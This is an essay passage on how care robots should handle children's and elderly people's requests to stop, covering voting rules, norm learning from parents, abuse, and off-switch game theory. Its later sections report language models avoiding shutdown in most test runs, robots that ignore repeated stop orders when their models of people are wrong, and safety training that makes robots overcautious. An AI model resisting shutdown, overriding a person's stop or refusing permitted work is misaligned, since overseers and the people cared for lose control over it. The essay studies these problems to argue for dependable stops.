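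That example is again a request to act. Ramanayake and Nallur also describe a robot that monitors an older person, who tells it not to follow them into the bathroom. The robot could wait outside, and go in or call a care worker only if the person takes much longer than usual. Calling a care worker seems better, since the person keeps their privacy on most days and someone still comes if they fall.

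Guardians may want the robot because it can overrule the patient. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, describe an earlier study of people who cared for a relative with dementia. These caregivers found it hard to restrict someone they loved, and wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party that would make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. Their wish is understandable, but the caregiver would still have made the decision, and the robot would be neutral only in the sense that nobody would feel guilty.

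Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a more formal way to settle such conflicts. In their example, a caregiver and an older person disagree about whether to repeat a test of frailty. The robot treats each person's reasons, and its own observations, as arguments with a strength between 0 and 1. Each option starts with the same base score, *b*. The robot adds up the strengths of the arguments for an option and subtracts those against it to get a total, *E*. If *E* is positive, the option's final score is:

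score = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

If *E* is negative, a similar formula lowers the score. The robot picks the option with the highest score, and in a tie it can ask the people for more reasons.

Suppose repeating the test and not repeating it both start with a score of 0.5. The caregiver's reason for repeating it has a strength of 0.8, and the older person's reason for refusing, that they don't feel safe, has a strength of 0.6. Repeating the test then scores 0.70 and not repeating it scores 0.63, so the test goes ahead. If the robot then detects a risk of falling and adds it as a reason of strength 0.5 against repeating the test, the score for not repeating it rises to 0.77 and the robot decides not to repeat it.

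The advantage is that anyone can see why the robot chose as it did. But in the first round the robot would have tested a person who had said they felt unsafe, because someone had set the strength of that fear at 0.6. Whoever sets the strengths has most of the power. The method could help a family or a care home plan next week's exercises, but it shouldn't decide whether the robot stops, because an objection should stop the robot however low its score.

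### The people a vote leaves out

The earlier figures for three children apply when all of them can see the wrongdoing, but often only one can. Suppose the robot's grip hurts one child, who objects with probability 0.7, while the other two notice nothing and object with probability 0.1 each. The any-one rule still catches 76% of these cases. The two-of-three rule catches 14% and the all-three rule less than 1%, so a vote protects a child least when the robot is hurting only that child.

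Ramanayake and Nallur give an example with adults. A resident is visiting a bedridden neighbour when a relative calls her on a video robot. The resident and the caller are happy for the robot to come in, but the neighbour doesn't want anyone to see her. A majority vote would let the robot in, even though it is the neighbour's bedroom and her face would be on the screen.

A dominant sibling can distort a vote by glaring at the others, and the technology can distort it further. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of smart homes, describes a family whose voice assistant responded best to eight-year-old Henry and worst to his mother, who often had to ask him to repeat her commands. A robot that recognizes one child's speech better than the others' counts more of that child's votes. Unlike the any-one rule, voting also requires the robot to identify who is speaking, and one of the reminder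 robots that Xu, Michaelis and colleagues tested mistook a daughter for her mother.

Dominant siblings are also a problem under the any-one rule, since an older brother could halt the robot every time it reads to his sister. When the robot is doing something only to her, his "stop" should pause it while it asks her whether she wants to go on. This lets him raise the alarm if she is in trouble without letting him end the story on his own.

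Some people being cared for, such as babies, can't vote. If one of the three children is a baby who never objects, the all-three rule catches no wrongdoing, the two-of-three rule catches 49% and the any-one rule catches 91%. But the any-one rule helps the baby only if the older children notice what is happening, so an adult has to watch on the baby's behalf.

People with dementia may be able to take part on some days and not others. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants stressed that a caregiver should sometimes be involved when the robot detects disorientation. Involving a caregiver gives the person help but doesn't settle whose wishes count. The literature review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) lists as open questions who should decide for people with cognitive impairments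 and whether a robot may ever act without consent to protect someone. Whatever the answers, a disoriented resident's push should still count as a "stop".

### Agreement to continue

Supporters of the consensus model can answer most of these objections by requiring everyone to agree before the robot continues, rather than before it stops. Any one person can then stop the robot, and a child it is hurting no longer has to persuade anyone. This is the any-one rule from the first table, so the group can keep its principle of consensus and still catch 97% of wrongdoing.

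The difficulty is then in restarting the robot, because if everyone must also agree before it resumes, one stubborn child can keep it switched off all afternoon. The group can often avoid this by splitting up, so that the robot reads to two children in the kitchen while the third plays elsewhere. If they can't split up, the robot could do whatever bothers people least, such as driving slowly or turning the music off, until an adult settles the argument. The robot should resume washing or lifting someone only if that person is willing, whether or not the others agree.

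In a large nursery group, one child's objection could pause the story for a few seconds while the robot or a teacher checks on that child, and several objections could end it. The robot would still pause often, but a child in trouble wouldn't have to wait for four others to notice.

None of this helps when the whole group agrees on something harmful. Three siblings may love being lifted onto the garage roof by a robot, and none of them will say "stop". Someone outside the group has to set limits beforehand, and in most families that will be a parent.

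## Can parents set the limits by showing approval and disapproval?

Parents can set most of the limits on what a robot does with their child, but teaching the robot those limits through approval and disapproval alone is slow and error-prone. Plain instructions work better for the most important rules. A few rules, including the one that lets the child stop the robot, should stay in place even when a parent wants to remove them.

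### Why parents are the obvious choice

Parents are already responsible for the child, and they know things no manufacturer could. They may know that she hates mint, or that she cries at bedtime after a long day at nursery but is fine ten minutes later. Parents can also forbid things the children wouldn't object to. If three siblings want the robot to lift them onto the garage roof, none of them will object, but a parent can forbid it in one sentence before the robot goes outside.

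Households also differ in what they accept. Some families let five-year-olds shut the bathroom door and others don't, and both arrangements can be good. On the parental model, the robot follows the household's own standards, which it learns through norm signalling: parents show it which conduct is acceptable by approving, correcting or instructing. Much of this takes no extra effort, because parents already do it with their children.

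However, parents would be both setting limits in advance and reacting to what the robot is doing. They can set limits from anywhere, but they can react only if they are watching. The parent in the toothbrushing case is at work, and so can only set limits in advance.

### How babies use a parent's face

Babies learn from approval and disapproval before they can follow instructions. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologist James Sorce and his colleagues placed one-year-olds on a glass-topped table with a shallow drop visible beneath the glass. The mother stood at the far side and posed an expression. When she looked happy, 14 of 19 babies crawled across. When she looked afraid, none of 17 did. Babies consult the face mostly when they are unsure. With no drop in view, few looked at their mother, and those who saw a frightened face hesitated but crossed anyway.

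A robot could copy this. If it wasn't sure whether to keep brushing, it would take the brush out, turn to the parent, look for a nod or a frown, and store the answer with the situation.

The baby has some advantages that engineers would struggle to reproduce. It notices when it is unsure, whereas a robot that wrongly classifies a situation as safe won't check the parent's face. The baby and the mother are also both attending to the drop, so the baby can tell what her fear is about. A father who frowns in the bathroom doorway may be reacting to the pressure of the brush, the foam on the floor or an email from work. The mothers in the experiment also posed their expressions, which are easier to read than a tired parent's face at bedtime.

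Every baby who saw a frightened face stopped, but only about three-quarters of those who saw a happy face went ahead. Robot designers might want to imitate this asymmetry. A parent's disapproval should be enough to stop the robot, but approval should let it continue only if the child is also willing.

### What praise and scolding leave out

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) lists four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms: explicit instructions, what others do, the consequences of what they do, and social approval or disapproval. Approval provides little evidence because people rarely praise behaviour they expect, such as standing in a queue or not cheating on a test.

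Disapproval is more useful, and its intensity gives some idea of how much the rule matters, but it comes only after someone has broken the rule. A mother can't frown at a robot for brushing too hard until it has already hurt the child. Malle and colleagues call this a costly form of learning and don't want robots to learn by trial and error on people. They also point out that disapproval is rarer in societies where most people comply, which is where one would most like a robot to learn.

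Silence is harder to interpret than approval or disapproval. A parent who says nothing may be content, or may be distracted by a phone. If the robot counted silence as approval, it could become a little rougher each week without anyone agreeing to it.

A robot that learns only from reward and punishment learns which action works best in a situation, but not the rule behind it, so it can't tell a parent what it has learned or notice that two rules conflict. The 2019 paper therefore recommends that engineers give the robot a starting set of norms, and that the robot then learn from instruction, observation and feedback, and ask for advice when it needs to. Robots that run on today's language models can at least state a rule in words, but that doesn't guarantee they will follow it. Han, Kim and Jo found that household-robot planners ignored the values they were supposed to put first.

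### How to teach a robot norms

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, turned this mixture into a method. They define a norm as an instruction to do something, or not to do it, in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so that is only a preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm. Each norm has five parts:

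norm = (community, context, action, force, prevalence)

Force is how strongly people demand the action. It runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for something merely permitted, to +1 for the strictest requirement. Prevalence is how widely people obey. The method then has four stages, which the paper illustrates with a robot that assists nurses:

1. Researchers collect the community's norms. They ask people what one should and shouldn't do in particular places, interview those involved, and read training materials and hospital manuals. This gives the robot a starting set that nobody expects to be complete.
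2. Engineers store the norms by context and force. When the robot recognises that it is in a patient's room, it activates the norms for that room and ignores the rest. Additional details can change the set, so "be quiet" gives way to "answer the question" if the patient asks one.
3. The robot plays a "norm learning game" with people from the community. They give it a task, such as taking medication to Ms Jones, and it proposes a plan. They then correct the plan before any real patient is involved.
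4. Researchers repeat the test in more realistic settings, first in virtual reality and then with a physical robot. The robot goes to work only once people find it reliable, and it continues to learn there.

Malle and colleagues tried out the first stage. They showed 80 people pictures of eight places, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. People came up with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than requirements per place. Of the 80 most common requirements, 70 belonged to only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. In a second study, 100 people judged whether particular norms fitted a place. They recognised its requirements almost unanimously, but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions.

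Going by that last result, parents instructing a new robot will probably list the jobs it should do and forget much of what it mustn't do. The setup process should therefore have them list, room by room, what the robot must never do.

These studies show that strangers share a good deal of knowledge about libraries, but not that a robot can learn a family's rules. As of 2020, the method had not been fully tested. A family is also a very small community. Among a hundred teachers, one person's odd opinion has little effect, but in a household with one parent, the robot would learn from that parent alone. By the paper's definition, a rule that only one mother holds is closer to a preference than a norm. She doesn't need her neighbours' agreement to keep her children off the roof, but without other people's answers, the robot would also learn her mistakes uncorrected.

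### "Brush gently, and pause if she cries"

Suppose a parent tells the robot to brush a child "gently" and what to do "if she cries". The robot needs more detail than this. It has to turn "gently" into a specific pressure, which few parents could name. They could instead let the robot brush the back of their own hand and say "softer" until it feels right. "If she cries" creates a second context, brushing a crying child, which has its own norms.

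The parent could then rehearse with the robot and a doll, in a home version of the norm learning game. Malle and colleagues expect three kinds of mistake, and all three could happen in these rehearsals.

| Mistake | What the robot does | What the parent might say |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads the context | Pauses because a baby is crying on television | "That isn't her." |
| It is missing a norm | Pauses with the brush still in her mouth | "Take the brush out when you pause." |
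| It gives a norm the wrong force | Finishes the back teeth before pausing | "Pausing matters more than finishing." |

The third mistake is the most worrying because it can occur even when every number looks sensible. In this method, a robot that can't obey all its norms chooses the action that breaks norms with the lowest total force. The paper treats efficiency as one more norm and suggests a mild force of 0.3. Suppose finishing the teeth on time has a force of 0.7 and pausing when the child cries has a force of 0.9. If the robot carries on, it breaks only the pausing norm, for a total of 0.9. If it pauses, it finishes late and works inefficiently, for a total of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. So the robot goes on brushing a crying child's teeth, although the parent gave pausing the highest score of the three.

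Raising 0.9 to 1 would only produce a tie, and with one more minor norm, the others would again outweigh the pause. Such trade-offs are deliberate, since people accept a lie that saves a life. Malle and colleagues also suggest that the robot might have to consult a supervisor before making some of them, but here the supervisor is away at work. It is better to keep the pause out of the sum. The robot can then weigh speed against thoroughness while the child is content, but it pauses whenever she cries.

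The parent's rule also covers less than it seems to, because it mentions crying but not a child who goes rigid or says "stop" without tears. A robot that paused only for the reasons the parent had thought of would leave the child worse off than a robot with an ordinary stop and no instruction from the parent.

### Would the robot learn bad norms?

A robot could learn a community's norms perfectly and still behave badly, because what people expect of each other isn't always right. The starting set of norms will also reflect the people who wrote it. A design team might assume that a polite child looks adults in the eye, which some families consider rude, and its robot would then correct children for doing what their families consider polite. Involving a wider range of families in the design would help, but letting parents read and edit the norms is more reliable, since no design team will think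 of everyone.

People who choose norms for others tend to choose what they believe is good for those people. This is a strong objection to a hospital robot that tells a grown man to lose weight. It is weaker when the robot looks after a four-year-old, whose parents make such choices every day, but it becomes stronger again if the manufacturer decides that all children should be in bed by seven and the robot nags the parents about it.

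Parents don't always say what they believe when asked. Some smack their children mainly because they think other parents will see them as weak if they don't. If enough parents privately dislike smacking but nobody admits it, a survey will show support for it, and a robot that accepts the result will make smacking look even more popular. Private conversations would produce better answers than a public vote or a questionnaire that others at home can see.

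Learning by observation has a similar fault. A couple may believe in sharing chores equally and still ask their daughter to lay the table every night. The robot will learn this habit and start reminding her. An explicit instruction is better here, because a parent who has to say "remind Anna, not Tom" may notice that it is unfair.

Children also outgrow rules. When the girl starts shutting the bathroom door at nine, she may be breaking a rule, or the rule may have lapsed unannounced, and at first the two look the same. If the robot quickly revises its rules to fit her behavior, she can end the bedtime rule by ignoring it for a week, but if it revises them slowly, it will keep treating her as a four-year-old. A crude but workable solution would be for every rule about her body and privacy to expire on her birthday unless a parent renews it, preferably after talking to her.

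The hardest objection to answer is that the robot changes the norms it is learning. Once it brushes the child's teeth every evening, her parents may stop checking them, and after a year nobody in the family finds this odd. The robot would learn the new norm as accurately as the old one. Better learning would not help, so someone has to ask now and then whether the family likes what it has got used to.

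None of this is a good reason to build robots that ignore household norms, because those robots would follow the company's norms instead.

### Do parents and children want the same limits?

They often don't. *Our business, not the robot's* (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops at a science museum in Indiana about a small tabletop robot called Haru. Eight families took part, and the analysis covers six, whose children were seven or older. Parents and children separately answered 36 questions about what Haru might do in a kitchen, dining room and bedroom, such as telling a parent that a child had eaten an extra cookie. Each family then answered the questions again together.

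Before talking, parents and children agreed on about half of the questions, and the children said yes more often. Their joint answers differed significantly from the children's original answers but not from the parents'. Parents still changed 10 answers on average, compared with 14 for the children. Parents mostly got their way on questions about the bedroom, but on homework parents and children got their way about equally often. One mother, who thought she had said no to every homework question, agreed to let the robot photograph a confused child's face after her daughter argued that it was fine if the robot was her own. The mother took this to mean that the pictures wouldn't go anywhere else.

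If that mother had set the controls alone on her phone, the answer would have been no, and she would never have heard the reason. That is an argument for parents and children to set up the robot together, even if the parent keeps the final say. Some families also answered "maybe" instead of yes or no, which a simple on/off switch can't record. However, the study is tiny, and the families were discussing a robot that talks and watches. None of the questions were about touch, which a child might well want to limit more strictly than her parents would.

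The home-reminder study better shows what parents would ask a robot to do. Ten families chose routines from a set of 20, most of which were about children. Seven chose limits on screens and other fun activities, and five chose toothbrushing before bed. The robot gave 77 reminders across the eight homes that went on to host it, 49 of them because its camera had detected a suitable moment. One mother was pleased when her son checked in with the robot, then went upstairs and brushed his teeth unprompted. Another boy took his iPad upstairs to his bedroom, where the robot couldn't follow, perhaps to escape reminders about screen time.

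Other children ignored the robot. One told Xu and colleagues why its reminders didn't worry him: "After all, it won't hit me... unless it tells my parents." He understood the parental model, in which any power the robot had over him came from his parents.

In the study of school-related activities, 14 families with children aged 9 to 12 enrolled and 10 completed a week with the robot. Parents entered schedules, checklists and topics of conversation in a shared spreadsheet, so they set most of the limits before the robot arrived. Nine of the ten families thought the robot helped them communicate about school. But in the home where the father pushed hardest for the activities, the children compared them to chores, though they said they would probably still use the robot from time to time if they could use it on their own terms.

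Parents and children disagreed mostly about how much help the robot should give. One girl wanted it to tell her when a maths answer needed correcting, and her father immediately said he would tell it not to do her homework. Most families found a compromise between the parents' control and the child's. But Xu and colleagues concede that many of their findings rely on parents' accounts, so the children may have been less satisfied than those findings suggest.

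### Absent parents, divided parents and a robot that argues

A parent who is out of the house may not see a message, so the robot often has only earlier instructions, and these go out of date quickly. During the four days of the reminder study, one girl fell ill and her morning and bedtime routines changed. Another family moved dinner to the patio, so the robot had trouble reminding them to put their phones away. It also warned a boy about screen time while he was reading a book with a friend, and he laughed and told it he was reading. Such errors are funny when a robot only talks, but a robot that washes children might insist on bathing a girl with a fever.

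A parent's earlier approval shouldn't still count if the situation has changed or the child objects. If the parent doesn't answer, the robot should do whatever is easiest to undo, which for toothbrushing means not brushing.

Two parents can also send opposite signals. In the home where the father was keen on the school activities, the mother sometimes switched the robot off because its reminders distracted her. Letting either parent stop the robot without the other's permission seems reasonable there, since the children lost nothing important. The robot could require both parents to agree before it does anything intimate or risky. This rule fails for care the child needs, because a father who distrusts antibiotics could block a prescribed course, and separated parents could refuse permission to punish each other. The robot should give prescribed medicine according to the doctor's instructions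 until the adults have settled the argument, in court if necessary.

A robot can also weaken a parent's "no" by responding with a reasonable compromise. The father who asked to turn off the prototype's homework answers wanted a ban, but got a compromise he hadn't offered. Children may also take the robot's side. One girl told the robot it was her new best friend and "just like a sibling", and parents in both 2026 studies said their children listened to the robot more readily than to them.

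If a parent tells the robot to stop doing something, it should stop, and it shouldn't negotiate in front of the child. But if a child asks for the brushing to end, a parent may say "no" to the child and mean that the robot should carry on. The robot should still stop, and the parent can finish the brushing.

### What the law gives guardians

Existing duties mostly concern data, screen time and conversation. In the European Union, an online service that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16. Member states can lower that age, but not below 13. China's Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since 1 January 2024, require games, streaming services and social networks to offer a mode for minors that lets guardians manage time, permissions and spending.

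California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. The law doesn't require the operator to give parents a control panel. A care robot that chats with a child and remembers her might well count as a companion chatbot.

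The spending limits and break reminders in these laws suit a product that the child can put down. A manufacturer could comply with all three laws and still give parents no way to make the robot take a toothbrush out of a child's mouth.

### When the parent is the danger

All of these controls depend on the parent meaning well. Abusive people already use cameras, locks and speakers in the home to watch and frighten those they live with, and researchers have begun to describe robot-facilitated abuse. A robot can follow a child from room to room, block a doorway, hold her still or keep food from her, all without getting tired. One parent can also use the controls against the other, because often one person installs the robot and holds the password.

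Norm learning makes this worse. A father who approves when the robot shuts his son in a bedroom, and scolds it when it lets the boy out, is teaching it clearly and consistently. In the 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues acknowledge that some people will try to corrupt a robot, but they trust the community to make up for bad teachers, as it does for children. A hospital ward has enough other people to do that, but a violent home may have only the child, whose disapproval the father is training the robot to ignore.

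Whether a robot could recognise and report abuse is part of a wider question about its role in child protection. Levinson, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) put that wider question to eight specialists in robotics, child technology, psychology and psychiatry in *Expert Insights on Robots for Safeguarding Children*. The specialists agreed that robots shouldn't be responsible for judgement calls, but thought they could be a valuable addition to a safeguarding team. The same researchers have since taken the subject to community groups in *Social Robots as Active Safeguards for Children's Welfare*, a 2026 conference paper that Dogan and colleagues cite.

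The specialists are probably right about judgement calls. Abuse is rare compared with ordinary family rows, so even if a detector were fairly accurate, most of the parents it flagged would be innocent. Families also don't want a robot that informs on them. At the museum in Indiana, one mother objected to the robot reporting even an extra cookie, saying "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." But her family had volunteered to talk about robots, and she said this in front of her daughter, when a child who was afraid of her mother would have found it hard to disagree aloud.

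A robot can refuse certain orders without judging the parent. If it never locks a child in, never withholds food as a punishment and never holds a child down except in immediate danger, it doesn't matter whether the person giving the order is cruel or just exhausted. The manufacturer would have to fix these limits so that no parent's password could remove them, and the child's ability to stop the robot should be protected in the same way. Good parents would lose very little authority, since they could still do in person anything the law allows.

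Because some homes are not safe, the robot's reports to parents need extra care. The boy who said that the robot wouldn't hit him unless it told his parents may have been joking, but in a violent family a nightly list of refusals could get a child beaten. Parents can act on a message that the teeth still need brushing without knowing how often the child said "stop". The robot could also let a child call a helpline, or a relative she has chosen, and keep the call out of the log her parents see. The child would then decide that something was wrong, and a trained person would assess the situation.

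## When would a robot have reason to accept a stop it thinks mistaken?

A robot programmed only to get good results for a child has reason to obey her "stop" when her judgement is good enough. Small children's judgement often isn't, so their stop needs another basis. A simple model from AI research shows when a child's judgement is too poor to give the robot a reason to obey.

### The off-switch game

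Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine one robot, one person and one possible action. The action has a value *U* for the person, which may be positive or negative. The robot has only probabilities for *U*, while the person can judge it, well or badly. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting the person, which yields *U*.
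- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can say what it intends to do and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot "prefers" an option only in the sense that its program picks whatever has the highest expected value for the person. If E stands for an average weighted by probability, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, then:

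gain from waiting = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is what waiting is worth, and the second is the better of acting and switching off.

A perfect judge allows every good action and stops every bad one. Waiting then gives the same result as acting when the action is good, and the same result as switching off when it is bad. Waiting is never the worse choice, so the average gain from waiting can't be negative. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, the gain is above zero, even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good.

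Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that brushing the four-year-old's teeth is worth +10, and a 0.2 probability that something is wrong, such as a sore gum, and brushing is worth −30. The expected value of brushing without consulting her is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

| Who decides | Good brushings stopped | Bad brushings stopped | Value of waiting | Gain over just brushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 0% | 100% | 8 | +6 |
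| A child who notices most harm | 50% | 90% | 3.4 | +1.4 |
| A child who objects mostly to harmless brushing | 80% | 60% | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The child who notices most harm also stops half of the good brushings, but the robot still does better by listening to her. The robot does better by ignoring the child in the last row. Such a child is plausible, because harmless brushing may tickle, while brushing that wears away the enamel may not hurt at all.

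A robot may also ignore a child's stops even if she notices every harm. In this example, the gain from waiting is 6*b* − 8*g*, where *b* is the share of bad brushings she stops and *g* the share of good ones. If she stops every bad brushing and 80% of the good ones, the gain is −0.4, so the robot ignores her. It would have obeyed the same child if the designer had scored a bad brushing at −35 instead of −30, and the designer probably chose −30 without ever meeting her.

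### What the robot learns from "stop"

When the robot defers in this game, it does so because the stop has changed its mind, so it isn't accepting a stop that it still thinks is mistaken. If the child who notices most harm says "stop", the expected value of brushing falls from 2 to about −2.4, and the robot now agrees with her. A "stop" from the child who objects mostly to harmless brushing raises the expected value to about 3.7, which makes the robot more confident that it should carry on.

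Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see the difficulty with children. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To allow for imperfect judgement, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

A person with a β near 0 judges perfectly, and one with a very large β decides as if by tossing a coin. With β at 10, the person would allow 73% of the good brushings and only 5% of the bad ones, which may be about right for a tired parent. The toddler in the car would have a high β and so would often make even serious mistakes.

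They also work out the gain when the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. An uncertain robot therefore has more reason to wait, while a robot that is fairly sure expects to lose more each time someone overrules it. A robot that is certain about *U* will wait only for a person who judges perfectly. Designers can't fix this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants does its job badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, so the difficulty doesn't depend on assuming bell curves.

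The original game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for asking and another for the person's oversight. In the toothbrushing example, a total penalty above 1.4 would make the robot ignore even the child who notices most harm.

Nor does good judgement always earn deference. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each know something that the other doesn't. For example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. The values of running the code are:

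| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. So the best AI sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user. A toothbrushing robot is in a similar position, because it knows how hard it is pressing and the child knows where it hurts. Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, but nobody can explain plaque and brush pressure to a four-year-old while her teeth are being brushed.

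### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from one decision to a long series of orders. The person knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot learns her values from her orders and decides each time whether to obey. If she has asked for gentle brushing ten times and then says "harder", the robot may treat that as a slip.

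"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person isn't perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Its advantage over an always-obedient robot was eventually greatest with the people who made the most mistakes, although it took longer to learn what they wanted. In a family, such a robot would end up obeying the youngest child least.

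That result assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong:

- If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys.
- If the model includes things she doesn't care about, the robot obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than blind obedience in the long run.
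- If the robot misjudges how error-prone she is, the effect depends on how it learns. A robot that picks whichever values make her past orders most likely behaves exactly as before. The theoretically best robot, which also uses its prior beliefs about her values, may behave differently.

The most worrying mistake for a caregiving robot is leaving a relevant factor out of its model. Suppose its model of toothbrushing includes cleanliness and time but not pain, and the child says "stop" because the brush has hit a sore gum. If no weighting of cleanliness and time could make stopping the best choice, the robot will never follow the order, however often she repeats it. It will attribute her "stop" to childish irrationality instead of the gap in its model.

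Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such omissions. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its own choice would have matched a first order. If many don't match, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. This is a sensible precaution, but their model assumes that the person's values never change, and a four-year-old can start to hate mint the evening after the trial ends. They advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and meanwhile making sure that robots err towards obedience.

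### A fixed rule or a right

A fixed rule could give the robot a reason to accept a child's stop even if trust in her judgement doesn't. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI system five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

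In a simplified version with only deference and the task, waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1. The value of any brushing lies between −30 and 30, so a deference weight of 31 is enough to outweigh it. For the child who objects mostly to harmless brushing, waiting scores 31 − 0.8 = 30.2 and ignoring her scores −31 + 2 = −29. The robot therefore waits, and would do so however poor her judgement was. In the norm-learning method of Malle and colleagues, several minor norms could together outweigh a pause. Nayebi's weights prevent this if the designer has correctly limited how much the task can be worth.

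The rule guarantees that the stop works, but Nayebi proves that a robot can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off. His guarantee of a benefit assumes that the person switches the robot off whenever she should, which a four-year-old won't do. In the example, the result is 2.8 worse per brushing when the robot obeys the child than when it ignores her.

The best explanation of why a family should accept that drawback appeals to a right. An adult can tell a dentist to stop drilling for a silly reason, and the dentist must stop, because the patient's right doesn't depend on having made good decisions before. A small child can't have that full right, since her parents may sometimes overrule her. But she could have a narrower right to have a machine stop handling her until a responsible adult decides what happens next. This fits the argument from unequal power and preserves the parents'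 authority. The right gives designers a reason to build in the rule, even if the robot doesn't understand that right.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an example of obeying without being persuaded. His dog picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat the thing than drop it, except when he has asked it to let go. A robot brushing a child's teeth could likewise prefer finishing to stopping, except when someone has said "stop". It could then accept a stop it still calculates to be mistaken, which the robot in the off-switch game cannot do.

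Writing such a rule into an AI model's instructions may not be enough. Thorstad describes an experiment in which 13 language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request would shut them down. The three most capable, all since superseded, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes, partly because clearer instructions removed the resistance in a later test of three models. But a child who wants a robot to stop can't be expected to find the clearest wording.

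### The case for refusing

A care robot shouldn't do everything people tell it to. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five questions a robot should ask before accepting an order. It should ask whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the action would break a moral or social norm. A robot that skips the last two questions might follow any stranger who tells it to, or tear a plank off a neighbour's fence because a builder asked for one more.

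People take a robot's refusal seriously. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a small Nao robot to knock down towers of drink cans, including one they had just seen it build. The robot protested, and began to act distressed if they insisted. Roughly a third to a half of the participants gave up before it ran out of refusals. That is encouraging if the order was wrong, but a robot that answered a stop with "But your teeth aren't clean yet!" might talk a child out of a justified objection, so it should take the toothbrush out of the child's mouth before it argues.

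A proposal for a 2023 robotics ethics competition applies the idea to old age. In Paster, Rogers and colleagues' *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, a resident called Mohammed has breathing problems and depression, and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag. The robot works through five steps:

1. It keeps standing goals in mind, including Mohammed's health.
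2. It identifies what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. It infers how he plans to do it. When he turns down chewing gum and insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette.
4. It checks this plan against the standing goals and finds a conflict.
5. It looks for a way out, such as refusing politely and suggesting meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues offer no guidance for several users who want different things. They also admit that the bag might contain only a phone, and that Mohammed may value smoking above his health, so the robot would be keeping a grown man from his own bag based on a guess. He can still ask someone else to fetch it, which makes a mistake tolerable.

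How a robot refuses also matters. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had people rate a robot's replies to risky orders, such as lifting a crate too heavy for it. People trusted the robot most when it offered a safe alternative, such as fetching a trolley. In their simulations, removing unsafe actions from the robot's options eliminated dangerous obedience, but safety training in general also made robots prone to excessive caution. A designer could use the same technique for stops, by removing "continue" from the options once a child has objected. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people how a robot should answer an order that was both wrong and hard for it to carry out, such as throwing hot coffee at someone. Their results favour always including the moral reason in the refusal.

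### Is refusing to stop different from refusing to act?

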